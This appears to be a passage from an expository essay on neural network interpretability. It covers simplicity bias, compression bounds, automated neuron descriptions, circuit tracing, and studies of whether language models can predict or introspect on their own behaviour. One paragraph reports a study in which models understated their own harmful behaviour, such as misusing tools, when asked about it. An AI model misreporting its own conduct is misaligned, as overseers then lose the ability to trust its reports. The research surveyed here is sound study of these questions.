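Valle Pérez and colleagues thought that this bias towards simplicity explains why trained networks do well on new inputs. Its effect was hard to separate from those of other properties, because choosing a different distribution for the weights hardly changes the bias in ReLU networks. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by replacing ReLU with tanh, an S-shaped function. In tanh networks, drawing the initial weights from a wider bell curve weakens the bias.

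Mingard and colleagues trained networks with ten layers of width 40 on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no errors, and tested them on the other 64. There are 2⁶⁴ functions that fit the training half perfectly, and a learner that picks one at random does no better than chance on the test half. Networks with a strong bias did much better than those with a weak one when the target function was simple. The advantage shrank as the target became more complex, and on very complex targets both did badly.

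The number of functions roughly doubles with each additional bit of complexity. In the strongly biased networks, the probability of each function roughly halves with each bit, so random weights produce simple and complex functions about equally often. The weakly biased networks made the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function, but complex functions outnumber simple ones by so much that these networks still mostly produced complex ones.

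These probabilities are for random weights, and training could in principle have overridden them. Mingard and colleagues accurately predicted the complexity of the trained networks' functions by combining these probabilities with a measure of how well functions of each complexity fit the data. This suggests that the bias carries over to trained networks at this scale.

Training can still produce a complex function if no simple function fits the data. Valle Pérez and colleagues cite experiments in which networks memorised randomly labelled photographs from CIFAR-10, a dataset with 50,000 training images in ten classes. By the counting argument, almost every random labelling of these images takes about 166,000 bits to describe. Any explanation that reproduces such a network's answers on the training images must contain that much information, even if the images are supplied with it.

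The evidence from real images is less direct. *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the same study, found that weakening the bias towards simplicity also led to more errors on handwritten digits and photographs. The networks were too large for the full calculation, and the paper treats simplicity as only one of many biases that networks probably have. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) questions attempts to link such results to a universal theory of learning. It argues that because every learning method makes restrictive assumptions, we should ask which kinds of data suit the assumptions of neural networks, as we would for any other method.

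### Compressing language models

Nobody can list all the outputs of a language model, but it is possible to measure how far the model can be compressed. One reason to do so is that compression gives a guarantee about performance on new data. If a model h has a description of L bits and n independent training examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ

$$R(h) \le \hat{R}(h) + \Delta\sqrt{\frac{L\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

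where R̂ is its average error on the training data, R is its expected error on new data, and Δ is the largest possible error. This too comes from counting, because there are few short descriptions and it is unlikely that any of them fits a large dataset by luck. With a million examples, Δ = 1 and δ = 0.01, a description of 100,000 bits guarantees that the two errors differ by at most about 0.19. With ten million bits, the formula guarantees nothing.

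Language models need a version of this bound that works with individual tokens. The best previous results came from storing each weight with only four bits, so the description still grew in proportion to the number of weights. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) describes the training process rather than the weights. A "student" model trains on text it generates, while a "teacher" model, trained on real data, chooses which of the student's samples to use. A random number generator with a known starting number can reproduce all the samples, so the description only has to record the teacher's choices, which take few bits when the two models nearly agree.

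For models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computation efficiently, the description takes roughly one bit per parameter. That figure falls as models grow, and the resulting guarantees become stronger. Larger models also need fewer bits in total than smaller ones to reach the same performance. Qiu and colleagues found that models trained on random strings had very short descriptions, since a model can learn little from one pass through random data. Models trained on text had the longest descriptions.

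The description covers the student, not the teacher or a model trained in the ordinary way. Qiu and colleagues also calculate the description's length without producing it, because the encoding time grows exponentially with the disagreement between student and teacher.

The weights of these models are clearly far from arbitrary, but at one bit per parameter, the description of a billion-parameter model would still fill 125 megabytes, about as much as 200 long novels. It would list the indices of the samples that the teacher chose, so reading it would not explain how the model works. To use it, someone would have to repeat roughly a full training run to recover the weights, and then run the model as usual.

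It is also unclear which kind of compression matters most for performance on new data. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) treats this as an open question and proposes a measure based on the course of training. The measure's correlation with the gap between training and test performance exceeded 0.9 on two sets of photographs.

### Simple functions without readable explanations

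A function may have a short description that is impossible to find from its behaviour. An encryption program with a fixed 128-bit key fits into a few kilobytes, but if the cipher is secure, nobody can feasibly work out the key from the program's outputs. A table of those outputs would look random, so its Lempel-Ziv complexity would be high even though a short program generates it.

A short description can also be hard to understand. Yampolskiy quotes work by José Hernández-Orallo and others that distinguishes how hard a string is to comprehend from how far it can be compressed and how long it takes to compute. On their account, Kolmogorov complexity measures how much information a string contains, not how hard it is to understand. No experiment on simplicity bias has tested whether people can understand the functions that networks are biased toward, although a seven-bit function with a very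 regular table is probably easy to understand.

One might try to train networks to have short descriptions from the start. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) proves that some training objectives for transformers would, if fully minimised, compress any dataset as far as possible, up to a constant and given enough computing resources. But the paper also reports potential difficulties in minimising them. Searching directly for short programs is no easier. For a single seven-bit function, trying every program of up to 107 bits would mean testing more than 10³² programs, some of which would never stop.

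## Explaining neurons by simulating them

The shortest program for a network's behaviour may be unreadable, but a plain English description is easy to read, and researchers can measure how well it predicts the network. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used OpenAI's GPT-4 to describe every neuron in GPT-2 XL, an older language model with 1.5 billion parameters. To test a description, they gave it to GPT-4 and asked how strongly the neuron would respond to each token of a text. They called this simulating the neuron. GPT-4 guesses the result from the description alone, without stepping through the calculation as Lipton's simulatability requires.

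### Scoring a description by simulation

The neurons that the method describes are the hidden units of the small feedforward network in each transformer layer. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers with 6,400 neurons each, or 307,200 in total. As Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues explain in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (2023), the OpenAI team ran 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens through the model and recorded each neuron's activation on every token. For each neuron, they then showed GPT-4 the five excerpts with the highest activations and asked for a short description.

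A second copy of GPT-4, the simulator, receives this description and some new excerpts, and predicts the activation on each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations, which is 1 if they rise and fall together perfectly and about 0 if they are unrelated. The square of the score is the share of the variation that the predictions can account for, so a score of 0.8 corresponds to 64 per cent and a score of 0.15 to about 2 per cent.

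A correlation doesn't show whether the simulator's errors matter to the network. For this, the team had a stricter test, ablation scoring, which puts the simulated activations into GPT-2 XL in place of the real ones. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, give the formula:

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}_x\big[D\big(m(x, n = s(x)),\, m(x)\big)\big]}{\mathbb{E}_x\big[D\big(m(x, n = \mu),\, m(x)\big)\big]}$$

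Here m(x) is the model's usual output on a text x, n is the neuron's activation, s(x) is the simulator's prediction, μ is the neuron's mean activation, and D measures how far apart two outputs are. The score is 1 if the substitution leaves the output unchanged, and 0 if it changes the output as much as holding the neuron at its mean does. Ablation scoring takes a lot of computation, so the team mostly used the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable proxy.

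In its summary of the work, published under the same title, OpenAI reported that over 1,000 neurons had descriptions scoring at least 0.8, but the vast majority of descriptions scored poorly. The average score in layer 10 was 0.147, and Atkinson and Feucht note that scores fell in deeper layers and in larger models. Lee and colleagues used a cheaper simulator and got an average of about 0.12 for randomly chosen neurons.

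OpenAI acknowledged several limits of the method. A neuron may respond to several unrelated things, or to something that people can't describe briefly. A description covers the text that activates a neuron but not the neuron's effect on the output. For example, a neuron that activates on full stops might help the model predict a capital letter or count sentences. The descriptions also capture only correlations, which may not hold on unusual text. Most of the neurons with good descriptions were "not very interesting", and GPT-4 wrote worse descriptions than people did.

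Some of the low scores may come from choosing single neurons as the unit to describe. The team also searched for directions, which are weighted combinations of neurons, by adjusting the weights to raise the score. In layer 10, these directions had an average score of 0.718. Because the search optimized for the score, some of the improvement may come from exploiting weaknesses in the scoring.

### The cost of using a description

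A neuron in GPT-2 XL has 1,600 input weights, so it needs about 3,200 operations per token once its inputs are available. A simulator with 8 billion parameters, which is small for a current language model, needs about 16 billion operations per token. Predicting the neuron's activation from its description therefore takes about five million times as much computation as running the neuron. GPT-4 is probably much larger. Atkinson and Feucht mention an estimate of 1.75 trillion parameters, which would raise the ratio to about a billion if GPT-4 used all of them on every token.

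This comparison leaves out the work earlier layers do to compute the neuron's inputs. But a forward pass through GPT-2 XL takes only about 3 billion operations per token, and it gives the exact activations of all 307,200 neurons. The simulator takes five times as much computation to estimate one neuron's activation. Simulating every neuron separately would take about 1.6 million times as much as running the model.

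A description takes up less space than the neuron's weights. GPT-4's description "Years, specifically four-digit years" has 36 characters, which take up 288 bits, while the neuron's weights take up 51,200 bits at 32 bits each. The description can be this short because the reader already knows English and what a year is. A computer needs the simulator's 8 billion weights to use it, although the same simulator works for every description.

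So these descriptions don't save computation. Their main advantage is that they relate a neuron directly to text, whereas its weights relate it to 1,600 other numbers that also need explaining. A person can read a description in seconds and guess how the neuron will respond to a new sentence. Researchers can also search all 307,200 descriptions for a topic and then examine the neurons they find. All of this depends on the descriptions being accurate, including on text that the scoring didn't cover.

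### Testing the best descriptions

Roughly 1,700 neurons, the top 0.6 per cent, had descriptions that scored at least 0.8. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested the descriptions of 300 of them. For each neuron, they had a language model list 20 words or phrases that fit the description and put them into sentences. They also searched a large body of text for phrases that activated the neuron, and checked whether those fit the description.

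On average, 64 per cent of the phrases that fit a description activated the neuron, and only half of the phrases that activated it fit the description. One neuron, which GPT-4 had described as responding to days of the week, responded to "Wednesday" in one sentence but not to "Thursday" in another. Among these 300 neurons, simulation scores were almost uncorrelated with accuracy on the new test (the correlation was −0.1).

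This test counts any activation above zero, so it is stricter than OpenAI's original claim, which was only that the descriptions accounted for most of what strongly activates these neurons. Some of the mismatches may therefore involve weak activations. But Huang and colleagues also show how a bad description can get a perfect score. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000", but its description is "the years 2000 and 2001", which is wrong about 2001. The score uses ten excerpts, five that activate the neuron most and five chosen at random. If one excerpt in 10,000 contains "2001", there is a 0.05 per cent chance that any of the five random ones does, so the error will almost certainly go undetected.

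The research group EleutherAI likewise found that simulation scoring favours descriptions that are too broad. Its example is a feature that responds to "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word stop" covers every case in which the feature is active, but also many in which it isn't.

Huang and colleagues then tested whether the model uses these neurons as their descriptions suggest. They gave GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The year after 2023 is" and replaced a neuron's activation with its value from the same prompt about the year 2000. If the neuron represents the year, the model should answer 2001. Other tasks involved unit conversion, verb tenses and capital cities. In most of them, replacing the neurons whose descriptions best matched the concept had no more effect than replacing the same number of random neurons. Neurons that GPT-4 had described as representing numbers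 did somewhat better.

Single neurons may be too small a unit for this kind of test. Huang and colleagues found no task in which replacing one neuron changed the model's behaviour, though replacing whole layers did. But the descriptions also failed to identify groups of neurons that mattered. Selecting neurons by measuring which ones responded to the relevant words worked much better than using the descriptions. In the first layer, the top 20 per cent of neurons chosen this way produced 80 per cent of the effect.

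### Cheaper tests and better descriptions

Later researchers have mostly described features instead of neurons. They obtain features from a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce a model's activations while using only a few of its many hidden units at a time. Each hidden unit is a feature, which tends to have a more consistent meaning than a neuron. One model can have millions of features, so the amount of compute needed for scoring matters more.

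Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, saw that full simulation was unnecessary for most features. A feature is inactive on nearly all text, so the main question is whether it is active, not how strongly. They therefore gave the scoring model easier tasks. The table shows the cost of testing each description on 100 excerpts, mostly with a 70-billion-parameter model as the scorer. (Embedding uses a much smaller model.)

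| Method | What the scoring model does | Input tokens per feature | Cost per 100,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, one token at a time | Predicts each activation in turn | 496,900 | $18,700 |
| Simulation, all at once | Predicts all activations in one pass | 104,900 | $3,600 |
| Fuzzing | Judges whether the marked tokens are the active ones | 19,600 | $676 |
| Detection | Judges whether the excerpt activates the feature | 17,000 | $588 |
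| Embedding | Measures how similar the description and excerpt are | 4,000 | $50 |

The cheaper methods are not necessarily worse than simulation. Paulo and colleagues had people rate how well 81 descriptions fit the text, and compared these ratings with the automatic scores. The correlation was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection, but only 0.32 for embedding. They estimate that writing descriptions for a million features costs $200, and that testing them costs more. Having people check descriptions is far more expensive. *Beyond Top Activations* (2026), a study of neuron descriptions, budgets about $2.20 for three people to check one description. At that price, checking all of GPT-2 XL's neurons would cost about $680,000, compared with about $2,100 for fuzzing.

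Some features are easier to describe by what they do to the output. Paulo and colleagues found one that makes a model write words to do with reputation but has no simple description in terms of the text that activates it. They therefore also tested descriptions of a feature's effects, by strengthening the feature and checking whether the description became easier to guess from the resulting text. Features that scored badly on fuzzing tended to do slightly better on this test. A feature with a poor fuzzing score may therefore still have a readable meaning, if it is described by its effects on the output instead of the text that activates it.

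Researchers have also tried to improve the descriptions. Lee and colleagues cut the average prompt from 2,338 tokens to 959 by listing only the most active tokens. This raised the scores with GPT-3.5 as the explainer but made no significant difference with GPT-4. Huang and colleagues had blamed some of the errors on the vagueness of English and suggested using a formal language instead. For example, it is unclear whether "pizza and related food items" includes all Italian food. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) introduces a structured language for describing features. Descriptions in this language are about as accurate as English ones but shorter and more consistent, and they helped people in user studies predict what features do.

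Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, replaced the single attempt at a description with a series of experiments. Their agent proposes competing descriptions, writes prompts that should distinguish them, and revises them based on the results. Its descriptions were better than those from a single attempt. Searching for counterexamples addresses the problem with "2000" and "2001", but finding a description this way takes more computation, and using it takes no less.

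### Replacing parts of the network

Even an accurate description of every neuron would leave out how the neurons work together. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic studied this by building a substitute for a language model from parts that are easier to interpret. Finding the smallest circuit, meaning the smallest set of connected parts that produces an output, is intractable in general, but they accept any circuit that is small enough to read and accounts for most of the output on one prompt.

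The stand-in keeps the model's attention layers and replaces the feedforward networks between them with a cross-layer transcoder. This is a set of features that each read the model's internal state at one layer and contribute to the feedforward output of that layer and every later one. If a^ℓ′ lists the activations of the features at layer ℓ′, and the matrix W^(ℓ′→ℓ) gives their contributions to layer ℓ, the transcoder's estimate of the feedforward output at layer ℓ is

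$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Training reduces the squared difference between this estimate and the true output, plus a penalty for using many features at once. The largest transcoder for a small 18-layer model had 10 million features, of which an average of 88 were active on each token. The largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models, had 30 million, with an average of 235 active.

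For the small model, the stand-in's most likely next token matched the original's on 50 per cent of the test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues included only prompts on which the original was right but less than 80 per cent confident, so the figure leaves out the easiest cases. Because the vocabulary is large, this is far better than chance. Small errors accumulate because errors in one layer change the input to the next.

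To explain the model's answer to a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore correct the stand-in for that prompt. They run the original model on the prompt, then add an error term to the stand-in at every layer and token, equal to the difference between the true feedforward output and the transcoder's estimate. They also fix the attention patterns, which determine how much information moves between tokens, at their values from the original run. The corrected stand-in reproduces the original model's output exactly on that prompt.

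With attention fixed, each feature's input is a sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and error terms. An attribution graph shows these contributions as arrows. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a program removes the parts of the graph with little influence on the answer. For "36+59=", the graph for Haiku shows several parallel paths. One computes the sum's last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9, while others estimate the sum's size, and together they give 95.

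In May 2025, Anthropic released software for making these graphs from models with public weights. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes the graphs as "(partially)" revealing the steps a model takes to produce an output.

### Explaining an inexact copy

The stand-in is much larger than the model it copies. If the small model's internal state had 1,000 numbers per token, the transcoder would have about 100 billion weights and would need about 20 billion operations per token just to find which of the 10 million features were active. Making a graph also requires running the original model first. As with GPT-4's descriptions, the benefit is readability, because a person only has to look at the few features that are active on the prompt.

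The exact match on that prompt is weak evidence for the explanation, because the error terms guarantee it. A transcoder with random weights would also match exactly once error terms were added, with nearly everything in those terms. How much the answer depends on the error terms is more informative. Ameisen and colleagues measure this with a replacement score, the share of the influence on the output that one can trace through features all the way back to the prompt. In one example the score was 0.61. The other 39 per cent of the influence came from error terms, which have no incoming arrows, so the graph doesn't show what produced them.

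Shrinking a graph to make it easier to read leaves out more of the computation. Ameisen and colleagues also use a more lenient completeness score, which gives partial credit when features account for only some of the inputs to an important part of the graph. On one prompt, this score fell from 0.87 for a graph with 236 nodes to 0.70 for one with 55 and 0.58 for one with 27. These scores don't cover attention. A graph can show that information moved from one word to another, but not why.

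Even if the features accounted for everything, the stand-in might reach the same answer as the original model through different steps. On an analogy about capital cities, a version with separate transcoders for each layer showed a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer version merged them into features at the first layer. The resulting graph is easier to read, but Ameisen and colleagues point out that it is unfaithful to the original model if that model builds up its answer over several layers.

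They look for such differences by changing a feature's activation in both the original model and the repaired stand-in. One layer later, the effects point in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but over more layers they diverge significantly, especially in size. The stand-in can therefore match the original exactly on one prompt without reliably predicting what the original would do if its internal state were different.

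Specific claims from a graph can still be tested on the original model, and the tests support many of them. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a final 6 in "36+59=", the path for the last digit weakened, but the paths for the approximate size barely changed. Haiku output 98 with high confidence. The tens digit was still correct, and the last digit was the one 9+9 would give. By the same pattern, suppressing the features for the final 9 should have given 92, since 6+6 ends in 2, but the output was 91.

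## Language models that predict their own answers

GPT-4's descriptions of neurons and Anthropic's substitute models explain a language model from outside. Researchers can also ask the model itself what it would answer to a question, or why. Lloyd concluded that it is "less efficient to simulate yourself than it is simply to be yourself", which suggests that a model can't answer such questions with little computation, even though asking it seems simpler.

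A language model can write out its answer and then describe it, which takes only slightly more computation than answering. Describing an answer that it hasn't written out is much harder.

### What fits into one forward pass

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and within a forward pass information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. Suppose a model would complete the phrase "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji", and a prompt asks for the second character of its completion. To answer "u" immediately, the model has to compute "Fuji" by some middle layer and extract the "u" in the remaining layers. If it normally needs every layer to determine the word, it has no layers left to extract the character. A longer prompt adds activations to each layer but doesn't increase the number of layers.

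The problem gets worse as answers get longer. The open-weight model Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers. It writes a 200-token film review in 200 passes, each of which depends on the tokens before it, so the whole computation can be 16,000 layers deep. If the model has to predict in a single token whether its review would be favourable, it has only 80 layers to do so. Unless it finds a shortcut, such as an early sign that the review will be negative, it can only guess from what is typical.

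The argument doesn't show that such shortcuts are rare. For example, if the prompt describes the film as dreadful, the verdict is easy to predict without writing the review.

### Predicting short answers

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) carried out the first large test of self-prediction in *Looking Inward*. Each question began "Suppose you were asked the following", then gave a prompt and asked about a property of the model's response, such as its second character, whether it would be an even number, or whether it would favour the option that brings in more money. They asked about a property because a model asked for the full response could ignore the hypothetical wording and simply respond to the prompt. The models had to answer without any written reasoning. To check a prediction, they ran the model on the original prompt at temperature 0, where it always picks the most likely token.

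Without special training, the models did about as well as someone who always guesses the most common response. Binder and colleagues then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested whether it could predict the same properties for kinds of prompt that were not in the training data. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6 to 49.4 per cent.

This improvement alone doesn't show that a model uses internal information, since the model could have learned general patterns from the examples. Binder and colleagues therefore trained a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour. Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself with 48.5 per cent accuracy, but GPT-4o, which is generally more capable, predicted Llama with only 31.8 per cent. Llama predicted GPT-4o with 36.6 per cent accuracy. More data would probably not have closed the gap, because GPT-4o's accuracy on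 Llama levelled off at 35.2 per cent after about 10,000 examples.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves, computing the answer in earlier layers and the property of that answer in later ones, as in the "Fuji" example. They did not test this by examining the models' internal computation, but two other results are consistent with the idea.

- They trained GPT-4o further on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which changed how it responded to other prompts as well. Where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and the old behaviour 21.7 per cent. If it had been relying on a memory of its earlier answers, the old behaviour should have come out ahead.
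- Llama's predictions also reflected how likely its various answers were, although it had trained only on the most likely ones. On one task, the average error in these probabilities was 8.7 percentage points after training on itself, compared with 21.3 for a model trained to predict it.

If self-simulation is the right account, self-prediction doesn't avoid any of the model's computation. When the answer is a single token, predicting one of its properties takes a forward pass, as does producing the answer. Running the model also gives the right result every time, while self-prediction is right about half the time. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that, for this reason, their tasks have no practical use.

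In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) count a process as introspection only if it is more reliable than anything a third party could do with equal or less computation. They credit Binder and colleagues with evidence of such introspection. But on a strict reading of the definition, the single-token predictions don't qualify, because a third party can run the model once and read off the answer.

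In one experiment, four models wrote a sentence and then judged whether their sampling temperature had been high or low. They nearly always said "high" after a request for a "crazy" sentence, whatever the true setting, and judged their own temperature no better than they judged that of other models. This is weak evidence about self-prediction, because the software applies the temperature after the last layer. The temperature therefore affects only the text, which any other model can read equally well.

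### Longer answers

The models that Binder and colleagues trained did no better than always guessing the most common answer when asked to predict the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of the main character in a story, or the length of a response. GPT-4o even failed to predict the third word of its output. These failures are expected if the models rely on self-simulation and have no shortcut, because their number of layers is fixed.

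Some of the relevant information may still be available before the model starts writing. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, trained simple classifiers on models' internal states just after the models read a prompt. The states contained information about the length of the coming response, the number of reasoning steps and the choice of characters in a story. These are close to the properties that the models in the earlier experiment failed to report. So there may be partial shortcuts that a classifier can use but that the model does not use when reporting on itself. The information might also be missing when the prompt appears inside a hypothetical question, since the model is then preparing a different response.

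In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) report a shortcut for GPT-5.2's written reasoning, a much longer computation. They gave the model ethical dilemmas with two options and used ten runs to estimate how often it chose each option after reasoning in writing. They then asked it to predict, without reasoning first, which option it would choose after reasoning. These predictions were closer to its reasoned choices than the answers it gave when asked to decide immediately.

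The measure of closeness, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, heavily penalises confident mistakes. Suppose the model chooses option B in 80 per cent of its reasoned runs. An immediate answer that puts 95 per cent on option A has a divergence of 1.9, while an uninformative 50–50 prediction has one of 0.2. Asking the model for a prediction might therefore improve the score just by making the model less confident. The result would be more convincing if the predictions also picked the right option more often.

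Asking a model about its overall tendencies seems to reveal very little. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured how often models did things such as give in to pushback or misuse a tool, and asked the models to predict these rates. The correlation between prediction and behaviour was 0.04, or 0.24 when the models could see the exact test items. Asking about "capable AI agents in general" worked just as well, with a correlation of 0.28. Asking a model about itself mainly led it to understate its harmful behaviour. Training a model on its own record improved some narrow predictions, but it also changed the behaviour the model was supposed to predict.

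A model with access to software tools can avoid the problem by running itself. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models usually fail to predict what they would have decided if the prompt had been different. The paper's solution lets the model send the altered prompt to a fresh copy of itself and read the response. This takes one more run, as Lloyd's argument would suggest, but it works for answers of any length.

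### Self-knowledge or similarity

A model might predict its own answers better than GPT-4o predicts them because GPT-4o is a very different model. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) controlled for this by comparing 21 models with public weights, some of which differed only in the random seed used for training.

Song and colleagues used pairs of sentences that differ in one respect, such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps". A model's probabilities for the two sentences show which it is more likely to produce. The researchers also asked each model which sentence was better English, and checked how well its answers matched its own probabilities and those of every other model. If a model has privileged access, meaning information about its internals that other models lack, its answers should match its own probabilities better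 than they match those of a near-identical model.

On the 294 sentence pairs where the models disagreed enough to be informative, no correlation between stated preferences and probabilities exceeded 0.25, even within a single model. Similar models matched each other better than dissimilar ones, but comparing a model with itself gave no further advantage. The result was the same when the models had to choose the more likely next word, including in strings of random words with no right answer. A next word is a single token, so answer length can't explain the failure.

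This is consistent with the results for trained models, since Binder and colleagues also found little self-prediction before training. It offers another explanation for the gap between Llama and GPT-4o. Naphade and colleagues found that untrained models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021), but they didn't control for similarity either. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) concludes that models do predict themselves better, because they can use their own learned concepts, but that this doesn't show any awareness of how they process information.

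Similarity and self-simulation are compatible explanations, because a copy with identical weights would carry out the same simulation and make the same predictions, and a near-copy would make nearly the same ones. The advantage comes from having nearly the same weights as the model being predicted, whether or not the model is predicting itself.

### Reporting how an answer came about

All these experiments ask models what they would answer. Even a perfect score would be little evidence that a model can report the process behind an answer, because a model that simulates itself arrives at "Fuji" by the usual process and can report the "u" without representing anything about that process. Similarly, many of the volunteers who correctly worked through a small network by hand couldn't say how it would respond to a changed input.

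Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that introspection in a strong sense requires both privileged access and a representation of the model's own internal states. Self-simulation would satisfy only the first requirement. They give the example of a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations are unusually large. Its reports could be accurate and would depend on internal states, but the rule doesn't monitor those states in any interesting sense.

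Singh and colleagues re-examined experiments that had seemed to show introspection. In one, by Li Ji-An and others, researchers sorted sentences into two groups according to a model's activations, gave the model some labelled examples and asked it to label new sentences. Singh and colleagues found that a simple classifier given only the words of the sentences did at least as well as the model. When they used labels unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model's accuracy fell almost to that of always guessing the more common label.

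In another experiment, Lindsey added a pattern of activations for some concept to a running model and asked the model whether it detected an injected "thought". Claude models sometimes did. A model can't pass this test from the prompt alone, because the pattern isn't in the prompt. Singh and colleagues repeated the test on open models and added trials in which they left the activations unchanged but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with the concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which had passed the original test, often reported these prompts as injected thoughts. Even when "the text was manipulated" was an available answer, they couldn't reliably distinguish altered prompts from altered activations. Their reports may therefore reflect only that something was unusual.

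The best evidence that models can report how they make decisions comes from models with special training. Singh and colleagues describe work by Plunkett and others, who trained models to make choices by giving random weights to different features of the options. The models could then accurately report the weights, which they couldn't have inferred from the question. But Plunkett and colleagues note that a model may be recalling facts about its preferences that it stored during training, rather than observing the decision as it makes it.

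### Training models to explain themselves

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained models directly on facts about their internals. They used existing interpretability methods to produce tens of thousands of correct explanations, then trained a copy of a model to give these explanations while keeping the original fixed. For comparison, they trained other models to explain the original.

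In two of their tasks, the explainer has to predict whether a change would alter the model's output and what the output would be. One task replaces an activation with its value from another prompt, for instance while the model is completing "Paris is the capital of". The other removes a hint such as "Hint: B" from a multiple-choice question. The table shows how often the whole explanation was correct when Qwen3-8B was the model being explained.

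| Task | Qwen3-8B, trained | Llama 3.1 8B, trained | Qwen3-8B, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace an activation | 64.0% | 54.1% | 5.0% |
| Remove a hint | 83.4% | 58.1% | 8.9% |

Before training, the model reported that the hint had changed its answer in only 8.6 per cent of cases, although the test was designed so that the hint changed it in about half. Training therefore made a large difference, and models learned more from training on themselves than on other models. Binder and colleagues had found no such advantage when models predicted whether a model would change its answer after a follow-up such as "Are you sure?". Llama predicted its own behaviour with 74.5 per cent accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5 per cent.

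In the remaining task, the explainer receives a direction in the model's internal state, inserted into the prompt as if it were a token, and describes the text that activates it. When the model being explained was Llama 3.1 8B, a trained copy of it scored 76.2 out of 100 for agreement with reference descriptions, Qwen3-8B scored 70.3, and a method that copied the description of the most similar training example scored 58.5. Self-explanation also needed less data. With 0.8 per cent of the training features, the Llama copy reached between 71 and 89 per cent of its final performance, depending on the measure, while Qwen reached between 24 and 66 per cent of its own.

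However, the older Llama 3 8B scored 77.0, not significantly different from the copy's score. The much larger Llama 3.1 70B scored only 74.1. As with judgements about grammar, the advantage seems to come from having similar internal states rather than from being the same model.

These tasks differ in how much they test knowledge of a model's internal process. Removing a hint only changes the input, so the explainer could succeed by simulating the answer to the shorter question. Replacing an activation tests whether the explainer knows how an internal change affects the output, but not whether it knows the steps in between. Describing a direction concerns part of the mechanism, but the researchers choose that part and give it to the explainer. None of the tasks requires a model to report which steps it took to answer a question.

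The tasks also differ in how much computation a trained explainer could save. Finding out what happens without the hint takes one forward pass, and so does replacing an activation once its new value is known. A trained explainer needs at least one pass to respond, so it saves nothing on either task, and it is sometimes wrong. For describing a direction, one short response from the explainer replaces the usual work of writing and testing descriptions with other models. This could save a lot of computation on a model with millions of features, once the training examples have been produced. Li and colleagues advise always checking such explanations with more rigorous methods in high-stakes cases, which would reduce the savings.

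## Proving a small transformer's accuracy without checking every input

A trained explainer can describe part of a model in one short response, but someone still has to check the description. An especially strict way to check an explanation is to base a proof on it. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) worked out how a small transformer finds the largest number in a list, then used their explanation to prove a lower bound on its accuracy over all possible lists. One of their proofs guarantees at least 95 per cent accuracy and takes thousands of times less computation than running the network on every list.

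### The task and the network

The network receives a list of K whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. In the main experiments K is 4, so there are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible lists.

The network is a one-layer transformer with a single attention operation and no feedforward network. Each number is a token, which the network represents by 32 values, and the network has 8,320 weights in total. Gross and colleagues trained 151 such networks from different random starting points, each on 384,000 random lists, less than 2.5 per cent of the possible ones. On average, the networks were right on 99.92 per cent of all lists.

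To produce an answer, the network compares the last number in the list with every number in it, including itself. It turns the results into attention weights that add up to 1, and mixes information from the four numbers in those proportions. Because there is no feedforward network, anyone can multiply the weight matrices together in advance, and nearly all of the computation then comes down to three 64-by-64 tables. Leaving out small terms that depend on position, the score of answer c for the list t₁, t₂, t₃, t₄ is

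$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_{i=1}^{4} \alpha_i\, C_{t_i,c} + D_{t_4,c}, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{e^{A_{t_4,t_i}/\sqrt{32}}}{\sum_j e^{A_{t_4,t_j}/\sqrt{32}}}$$

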